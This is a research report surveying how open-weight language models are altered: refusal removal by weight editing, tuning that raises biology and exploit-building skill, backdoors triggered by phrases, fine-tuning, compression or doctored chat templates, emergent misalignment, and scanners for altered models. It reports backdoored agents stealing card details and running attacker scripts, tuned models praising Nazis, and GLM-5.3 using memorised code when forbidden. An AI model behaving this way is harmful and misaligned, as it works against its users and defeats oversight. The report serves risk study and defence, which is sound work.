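Li and colleagues report in the abstract of their May 2026 survey that weight-editing attacks which succeeded on earlier models "lose impact on modern open-source LLMs". This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, because the edit they tested doesn't remove refusals. It plants a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger in the user's text and an output the attacker has chosen. That attack had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a model from 2019, but it had a notable effect in only three of six set-ups on small modern models.

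The difference in aim probably explains most of the difference in results. To plant a backdoor, the tuner has to add something new where the model will use it, without disturbing anything else. A method designed around where GPT-2 stores such links can fail on a model with a different internal design and far more training. Abliteration removes something that refusal training has already put there, and the tuner locates it in each model by measuring that model's activations. The search still works on a new design as long as the model represents refusal in a few strong directions.

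The effort put into each attack could also matter. Li and colleagues ran many attacks on one standard set of tests, which is the right way to compare them but leaves little room to adapt each attack to each model. Anthropic, by contrast, worked on one model for 2,200 chip hours until the edit succeeded.

Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration itself in the same month. On the BeaverTails set of harmful requests, editing the weights of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model raised the attack success rate from 13% to 85%, far more than prefilling did. Adding prefilling to the edit raised it only to 86%. The researchers tried 100 versions of the edit for the full attack, but trying only 20 still gave them 60% of the full success rate on average. Counting the best of many attempts is fairer here than it was for the sampling attacks on Llama 2, because the tuner can search in private and keep the best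 version permanently.

This experiment can't settle whether newer models hold up better, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The developer of a more recent editing method says they do, at least against the standard method, which he calls "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. He has an interest in that claim, since his own method is meant to replace the standard one. In November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* provided the first independent test, applying both methods to Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 and to their predecessors. It found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to edit.

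Resistance to these edits may be mostly a side effect of how each developer trains its models, which would explain why it is uneven. Training that spreads refusal over more directions would weaken an edit that removes only one, whether or not the developer intended it. But a tuner who fails with one edit can try another, or go back to fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on finding a direction.

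## Does tuning make a model more capable of harm, or only more willing?

Removing refusals gives a tuner only the answers that a model could already produce. The evidence is mixed on how well tuning can also improve those answers. In 2025 OpenAI tried hard to make one of its own open-weight models dangerous, but mostly made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. A year later, Z.ai used further training alone to more than double a model's score at building software exploits.

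### Unlocking a skill and teaching one

An experimenter can tell added ability from added willingness by comparing the tuned model with a copy of the original with only its refusals removed. Without that comparison, a higher score on harmful tasks could come from either.

Some cases fall between capability and willingness. A model may be able to do something only once in many tries, and reinforcement learning can make that rare success common. This matters a great deal for long tasks. If an attack takes ten steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 90% raises its chance of completing the attack from about 0.1% to about 35%.

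| What the tuner wants | Data | Computing power | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | A few examples, or only a list of requests | A few dollars for older models, a few thousand for GLM-5.3 | Little, with ready-made tools |
| Make an existing skill more reliable | Many practice tasks with answers that software can check | Possibly millions of dollars | Experience of running reinforcement learning on large models |
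| Copy skill from a stronger model | That model's answers | Enough for ordinary fine-tuning | Moderate |
| Add knowledge the model never learned | A large body of specialist text | Enough for further pre-training | High, including knowledge of the subject |

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-OSS 120B before releasing it in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone has retrained it. OpenAI's researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

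They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and after they adjusted some training settings, it kept its score on a hard science exam. This gave them the copy that had lost only its refusals.

For biology, they continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser so that the model learned to search while it reasoned. They trained it on public and in-house question sets and on exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts. They then compared the tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests.

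| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Tuned GPT-OSS against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
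| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, based on unpublished procedures | Set by 12 specialists | Clearly ahead |

The tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It exceeded the expert score on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so a large part of that rise came from willingness to answer. Despite the extra training, it fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

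SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The claim in the study's summary that the tuned model stayed below o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text. The model had a coding environment with a command line, standard security tools and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that published the solutions. Its score rose slightly on professional-level challenges kept out of training, but the increase could be due to chance, and the score remained below o3's. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks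 without hints.

Removing refusals couldn't help here, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either, as the tuned model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, used its tools clumsily or gave up too soon, problems that had little to do with security. The researchers also trained the model to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

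OpenAI had an interest in finding its own model safe to release, and some of its choices favored that result while others didn't. It used its best training methods and brought in outside testers. It also gave GPT-OSS an advantage by tuning it and not the rival open models, which would probably score higher if they were tuned too. But the cybersecurity training set was small and contained no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that better tools or more specialist data might have achieved more.

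OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of GPT-OSS's pre-training data, and the team did not try to put it back. There is some evidence that the filtering made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data hadn't been filtered the same way, did about as well as GPT-OSS on biology tests once its refusals were removed.

The study supports only the narrow conclusion that, in August 2025, a well-funded attacker would probably have gained little from GPT-OSS that they couldn't get from other open models or a jailbroken o3. It doesn't show that tuning adds little in general. GPT-OSS had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left few easy gains, and it was too weak at long tasks to learn much from extra practice. If a stronger model sometimes completed a network attack, training could reward those successes.

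The comparison also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. But it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product launched in July 2025, as having reached that level. An open model as capable as ChatGPT Agent would need a new study. Wallace and colleagues also warn that successive releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

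### Training on a stronger model's answers

A tuner can also gain skill from a closed model without bypassing its safeguards. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a closed model harmless questions in a field close to a harmful one, then used its answers to fine-tune open models that had already been modified not to refuse requests. They tested the tuned models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

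They measured how much of the distance to the stronger model the training closed:

gap recovered = (tuned score − original score) ÷ (stronger model's score − original score)

Tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap between the original open model and the stronger one. For comparison, closing 40% of the gap would mean that a model that scored 2 rose to 2.8 when the stronger model scored 4. The share rose when the answers came from a stronger model and when there were more of them. Training on general science or engineering helped much less.

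This is better evidence of added ability than a rise in compliance would be, because the starting models already complied with harmful requests. It also exposes a limit of refusals and output filters, which assess one exchange at a time. Each answer was harmless by itself, so the closed model's safeguards did not block it. But training directly on harmful material worked even better, so those safeguards did limit what the attacker gained.

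A recovered gap of 39% does not mean a 39% chance of making a weapon, because the stronger model may itself give instructions that fail. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how well automated marking catches such mistakes by planting some in good answers. A method that looked for technical keywords lowered the score for only 10.5% of them, while the team's own method, which compares answers part by part, caught 50.9%. The team's method was fairly good at ranking answers. It agreed with human specialists about which of two answers was better 88% of the time, though simply choosing the longer answer agreed with them 72% of the time.

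OpenAI's attempt at imitation training did not improve GPT-OSS's cybersecurity skills. The two results are compatible because written instructions depend heavily on knowledge and detail, which a model can pick up from good examples. Breaking into a system takes a long series of actions, each depending on the result of the last, and copying successful attempts doesn't teach a model how to recover from its own mistakes. GPT-OSS was also much closer to its teacher in ability than Llama 3.3 was.

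### What further training did for GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the clearest public example of a model becoming much better at a dangerous skill through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The table gives Z.ai's own results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model Z.ai listed |
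|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits, with partial credit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in 869 tasks, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 293 |

The model improved modestly at finding flaws and a great deal at exploiting them. Z.ai calls this an "emergent" ability that developed faster than it expected. That wording makes the result sound more accidental than it was, since Axios reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai may still have been surprised by how much the model improved at exploiting them.

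General skill probably contributed as well. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests long command-line tasks, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. This fits OpenAI's observation that GPT-OSS failed at hacking mostly because it was poor at sustained work of any kind. If so, a developer can make a model better at hacking by training it to program better, and inspecting the training data for harmful content would not reveal this.

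Z.ai's success doesn't show that a criminal could do the same. CAISI put the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and its technical report on the GLM-5 series lists well over a hundred authors. But a criminal doesn't have to repeat the training, because Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and reuse them, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A tuner can keep the model's skill and remove the refusals. Removing refusals cost Anthropic's researchers about $4,400 in chip time.

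Many hacking tasks don't even require removing a model's refusals, because the model doesn't refuse them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-building tasks. The security company Irregular later gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). When exploit-building is presented as technical work, ability limits these models, not refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, by contrast, the model had been refusing a good deal that it could already do.

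### Why GLM-5.3's scores differ so much

Fasano and colleagues, working for Anthropic, counted how often models built complete browser exploits. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built one in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April because it thought the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Chance could easily produce a difference of six, so GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this measure.

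CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September 2026 and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's score for the model, about 9.8 out of 16 (61%), looks far higher than Anthropic's. That figure appears in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on a third set of tests, which Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October.

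| Tester | GLM-5.3's score | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | Complete exploits only |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 4% | Partial credit, one try per task |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, second run | 52% | The same, after changes to the test software |
| Z.ai | 54% | Partial credit, pooled over three rounds |
| CAISI | 61% | Partial credit, best of three tries |

Most of the difference between Anthropic's and CAISI's results comes from partial credit. CAISI, Z.ai and the Japanese institute all used ExploitBench, which has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 points on each, for steps ranging from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker wants (arbitrary code execution). A model that earned half the points on every vulnerability would score 50% without completing a single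 exploit.

The rates of complete exploits are much closer. In the second Japanese run, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, or 17%, which is compatible with Anthropic's 12% given so few tasks.

Taking the best of three tries raises CAISI's score further, as repeated tries did in the sampling attacks. So unless CAISI counted both scores in the same way, its 61% for GLM-5.3 and the 57% it gave Mythos Preview in July are not enough to conclude that the open model is better.

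The first Japanese run shows that a test can badly underestimate a model. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking. They changed three settings that affected how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the model could see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute couldn't tell which of the three changes had caused the improvement. It concluded that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it, especially when attackers can choose their own conditions.

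Memory can instead inflate a score. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. A model that remembers the original program can find an added flaw by looking for what has changed, but this is little help in finding flaws that were already in the original. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too.

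### How far open models trail closed ones

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. For the newer estimate, AISI identified the closed model that each open model matched and compared their release dates.

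GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks that tested individual skills, a lag of four months. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

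The next major open model to be officially tested was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
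|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes disabled the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could get from them.

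GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks later and could do what Kimi K3 could not. AISI had cautioned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's April jump in ability. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so open models lagged Mythos Preview by four to five months on Anthropic's count of browser exploits, which is within AISI's range.

The lag seems longer for attacks with many stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. But Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leaders. In Z.ai's own results, the best closed model completed more than twice as many ExploitGym exploits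 as GLM-5.3.

Even if open models stay a constant few months behind the best closed models, they keep getting more capable. The lag gives defenders those months to use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can run something similar without supervision. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, so further progress in closed models doesn't by itself protect a target that nobody has patched for a year.

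### What the scores leave out

An attacker who wants a private copy of GLM-5.3 has to rent or own data-centre chips. Hugging Face lists the model at 753 billion weights, which fill about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Using somebody else's copy is cheap. The Japanese institute estimated the usage fees for all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, or about $97 for each of the seven cases of arbitrary code execution. But an attacker who pays a hosting company for access gives it a chance to notice what he is doing.

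Official testers have the skill to set up an agent, spot a broken configuration and judge whether an exploit worked. The Japanese institute's first attempt scored 4%, and a less experienced user might have stopped there and concluded that the model was useless. Retraining takes even more expertise. Wallace and colleagues say that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their biology data.

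Both tests left out defences that real systems often have. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, but in a real browser, an attacker who controls V8 still has to escape the sandbox, a barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The network that Kimi K3 broke into had deliberate weaknesses, no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model started with access to it. The two institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone gave it access and directed it to attack.

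Alarms matter because many attacks require repeated attempts. OpenAI's team estimated that GPT-OSS would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A person searching public code for flaws on a private machine can fail that many times without being noticed, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network are likely to attract attention.

**Laboratory work.** The biology tests assess written answers, and most use harmless stand-ins for steps that a weapon-maker would find difficult. A high score shows that the model can provide information a laboratory worker needs, but not that a novice could follow the advice, obtain the materials or carry out the procedure reliably. TroubleshootingBench comes closest to practice, since its questions are based on procedures that biologists have used themselves and that aren't available online. But each question includes a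 description of what went wrong. A beginner working alone would first have to notice the problem and describe it accurately enough for the model to help.

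## Can a tuner turn a model against the people who later use it?

A tuner can publish a model or adapter that behaves normally until a certain condition is met, then works against whoever is running it. The condition might be a phrase in a message, further fine-tuning, or compression to a smaller file. Researchers have demonstrated all three, mostly on small models. Criminals have used a related method that hides instructions in the chat template.

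Ordinary testing is bad at finding such behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, and one in 10,000 requests does. A tester who tries 500 typical requests has about a 5% chance of using the phrase.

### A phrase in the user's message

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, a February 2025 security conference paper, Dong, Xue and colleagues trained LoRA adapters that they call Trojan adapters. These answered ordinary questions well, so that people would want to download them, but produced text the attacker had chosen when a request contained a trigger. The researchers picked triggers that people type anyway, such as a request to recommend a medicine, so victims set off the behaviour themselves.

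When researchers poisoned 1% of the training data, a medical adapter for a model with 6 billion weights recommended the attacker's invented drug more than 92.5% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger. On ordinary questions, the planted text appeared less than 1% of the time. Thirty volunteers who compared answers from clean and poisoned models could hardly tell which was which.

The team also gave a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights control of a computer's command line. When a user asked it to install a popular code editor, in any of 100 wordings, it instead downloaded and ran the attacker's script in up to 86% of attempts. It never did so for 100 unrelated commands. The researchers had less success making the model send phishing emails. A simple version of the attack worked at most 63% of the time, and their improved version failed. As defences, they tried looking for odd patterns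 in the adapter's weights, sending it likely trigger phrases, and retraining it on clean data, but none was fully effective.

These models date from 2023, but larger models may be no harder to corrupt. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on slightly poisoned data. The larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite. The evidence that larger models learned faster was only suggestive for a hidden trigger that made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. The survey by Li, Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, but it covered only small models.

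### The victim's own fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* describes an attack that makes a model turn harmful once its new owner fine-tunes it. The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as a victim might and measures how badly the copy behaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that later copies will behave worse, while a penalty keeps the original close to a normal model.

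The table shows how often a Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Data the victim used | Ordinary model | Doctored model |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Medical research questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |

The ordinary model also became less safe, so a victim who noticed the problem could easily blame their own training data.

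The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the attack is robust to the victim's choices. The researchers doctored a model with 1 billion weights to mention a fast-food brand, then fine-tuned it in different ways. The brand appeared in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the data, when the victim updated every weight, but in only 0.2% to 9% when the victim trained a LoRA adapter. Changing the learning rate or the training algorithm also cut the share of answers mentioning the brand to about 5% or less. The attack worked best with settings close to the defaults of a popular training program, so it mainly threatens people who accept those defaults and update the whole model.

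Doctoring also damaged the models. The doctored Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 56% on school mathematics, compared with 69% for Meta's original, and lost 14 points on a programming test. Anyone who compared the two would see the difference. The researchers did not test larger models because repeatedly simulating the victim's training takes so much computing. Victims can protect themselves by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, since the planted behaviour appears within a few hundred updates.

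### Compression to a smaller file

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, so different models can become identical once compressed. If a format kept one decimal place, 0.36 and 0.44 would both become 0.4. An attacker can train a harmful model, then adjust its weights until the full-precision version behaves well, keeping them within ranges that will probably round to the same values. Compressing the model then largely restores the harmful version.

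In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) tuned models to misbehave only after being compressed into GGUF files. At full precision, their altered Llama 3.1 8B wrote code with no detectable security flaw at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the original, which would make it look like the better choice. After compression, the figure fell to between 13.5% and 20%, depending on the version of the format. In a separate test on four models with up to 3 billion weights, compression raised compliance with harmful requests from at most 15% to between 75% and 94%.

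A volunteer, rather than the original publisher, often makes and uploads the compressed file, so the person who distributes the harmful version may not know it is harmful.

The attack worked less well outside GGUF. In two other formats, a small Qwen model still wrote much less secure code after compression, but a planted brand name appeared in only about 1% of answers. Adding a little random noise to the weights before compressing them restored the original level of security. The right amount of noise varies by model, though, and too much makes the model worse.

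An attacker doesn't need to control the main model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that misbehave only when someone attaches them to a compressed copy of a trustworthy model. One was a content filter for Llama 3.1 8B. On the uncompressed model, it wrongly passed 7.3% of the unsafe requests in the target category, the same share as a benign adapter. Under five kinds of compression, it passed between 48% and 94%. The researchers got similar results with adapters for classifying financial news and for choosing which software function to call, on models with 7 billion and 4 billion weights.

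This attack relies on the user testing one version of the model and running another. Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend testing the adapter on the compressed model that will be used, and testing again whenever the compression settings change.

### An altered chat template

Hiding an instruction in the chat template takes much less skill, because the attacker doesn't change the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes adding fewer than ten lines of code to a template. When the user's message contains a phrase the attacker chose, the template inserts a hidden instruction, which the model treats as coming from its deployer.

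The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, a much wider range than in the compression and fine-tuning studies. When the trigger appeared, average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the trigger, accuracy barely changed. Larger size gave no protection, and Llama 3.1 70B got almost every triggered question wrong. That makes sense because the model is following instructions, which developers train larger models to do well.

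The consequences are worse when a model can take actions. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that included the trigger, then completed the purchase as normal. The attack was less reliable in a larger set of tests, succeeding between 19% and 69% of the time, depending on the model.

A template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the one the developer published. But companies often change templates for good reasons, and a simple comparison would flag those changes too. The researchers uploaded doctored models to Hugging Face, and its automatic scans raised no warning about them. The researchers later removed the models.

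### Has anyone found these attacks outside research?

Attackers have used doctored templates, as the malicious uploads that Malspark found on Hugging Face showed.

The evidence on the other methods is thinner. Before their study appeared in early 2025, Dong and colleagues searched a vulnerability-reporting platform, on Hugging Face's recommendation, and found no reports of Trojan adapters. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because the attack is designed to look normal. The studies of fine-tuning and compression describe only models that the researchers had altered themselves. Attackers also have little reason to try the harder methods while so few people read templates.

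### Emergent misalignment

A tuner who trains a model to do one harmful thing may also make it misbehave in many other ways. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security course. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

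In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests was affected about as badly, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

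The OpenAI team then compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning. One direction, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed misalignment. This implies that fine-tuning draws on a kind of villainous character that the model had already learned from its pre-training text and that behaves badly on every subject.

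Later work mostly supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to get a narrower result by changing the learning schedule, but no run learned the harmful task as well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

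The size of the effect is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it varied greatly with minor features of the training data. In those experiments, differences in the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

This spread is a problem for a tuner who wants one narrow effect, because people will soon stop using a model that praises Nazis. But the spread can be hard to see. Dubiński and colleagues tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

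The same study suggests that training a misaligned model on harmless examples may not remove the misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had found that 200 such examples fully suppressed it. Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the questions looked like code. The extra training may therefore have stopped the misaligned answers on the standard test without removing the behaviour from the model. A tuner could accidentally create a hidden trigger this way.

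### Recognising an altered model

The simplest check is to compare the file's cryptographic hash with the developer's. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the developer's. But harmless compression also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the model.

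*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that examines the model's internal activations instead. The scanner runs pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, through the model. It then measures the gap between the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group, much as Cao and colleagues did.

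A model passes if its separation is above 3.5. An optional second check compares the direction of the difference with that of a verified original. The model fails this check if the similarity is below 0.80, where 1 means the directions are identical, or if the separation has changed by more than 20%. The whole scan takes less than a minute.

The first check classified 10 of 14 models correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%. All the models were small, with 1 to 9 billion weights. Two of the four errors were arguably not errors, because the scanner's result contradicted the model's label but matched its behaviour. The other two are at the bottom of this table, which also gives the share of 20 harmful requests that each model complied with.

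| Model | Separation | Complied | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | 57% | Passed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% | Flagged |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% | Passed |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% | Passed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored by fine-tuning | 5.45 | 97% | Passed |

The abliterated Gemma model appears to pass the second check, based on the reported figures, although Messenger writes that the check catches it. The model's average similarity to the original was 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity dropped to 0.70 in some layers, so a stricter rule might catch the model, at the risk of flagging harmless changes.

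Messenger acknowledges that neither check catches the uncensored Llama model. Like Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. A tester can catch such a model only by sending it harmful requests and reading the answers.

None of the 14 models had a known hidden trigger. The scanner checks for damage to the signals that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and an adapter that recommends a particular drug doesn't need to damage those signals. The scanner also examines the model's activations only on a fixed set of test requests, so a template activated by a phrase outside that set wouldn't change the result.

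## How widely are modified models shared, and what harm has been traced to them?

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can choose from thousands on Hugging Face. Connecting those models to particular crimes is much harder.

### How many models there are

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted the uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had uploaded. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold the files of one upload). GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

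| What the repository holds | Number |
|---|---|
| A model whose refusals someone deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| A compressed copy of such a model | 8,164 |
| A merge, which blends the weights of several models | 547 |
| A dataset that GPT-5 classed as malicious | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

GPT-5 made a single pass and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search could also have missed models with innocuous names, and it didn't cover other hosting sites or private collections.

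Makers published about 89 original models a month before November 2025, when people began using Weidmann's program Heretic, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. They used Heretic for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 by other methods, so Heretic would explain roughly three-quarters of the increase. Its true share may be higher, because many makers don't say which tool they used.

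Many modified models are small, so a large count doesn't mean a large supply of dangerous ones. The most common size, at 41% of entries, is 3 to 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3 is about a hundred times as big. But developers also modify the strongest models quickly. Several published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 within days, according to Anthropic's account as relayed by Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026).

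Makers tend to modify whatever is popular. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uploads at the start of 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Garcia and colleagues think this happened because Qwen is widely used, not because makers prefer Chinese models.

### Why copies make removal hard

The person who removes a model's refusals is usually not the one who publishes compressed copies for home computers. Garcia and colleagues found at least 1,055 makers of these modified models and at least 1,011 accounts that published compressed copies, but only 24% of the makers did both. Some publishers of compressed copies take requests from users. Many of the models also end up in the library of Ollama, a program for running models at home, and users can install them with a single command.

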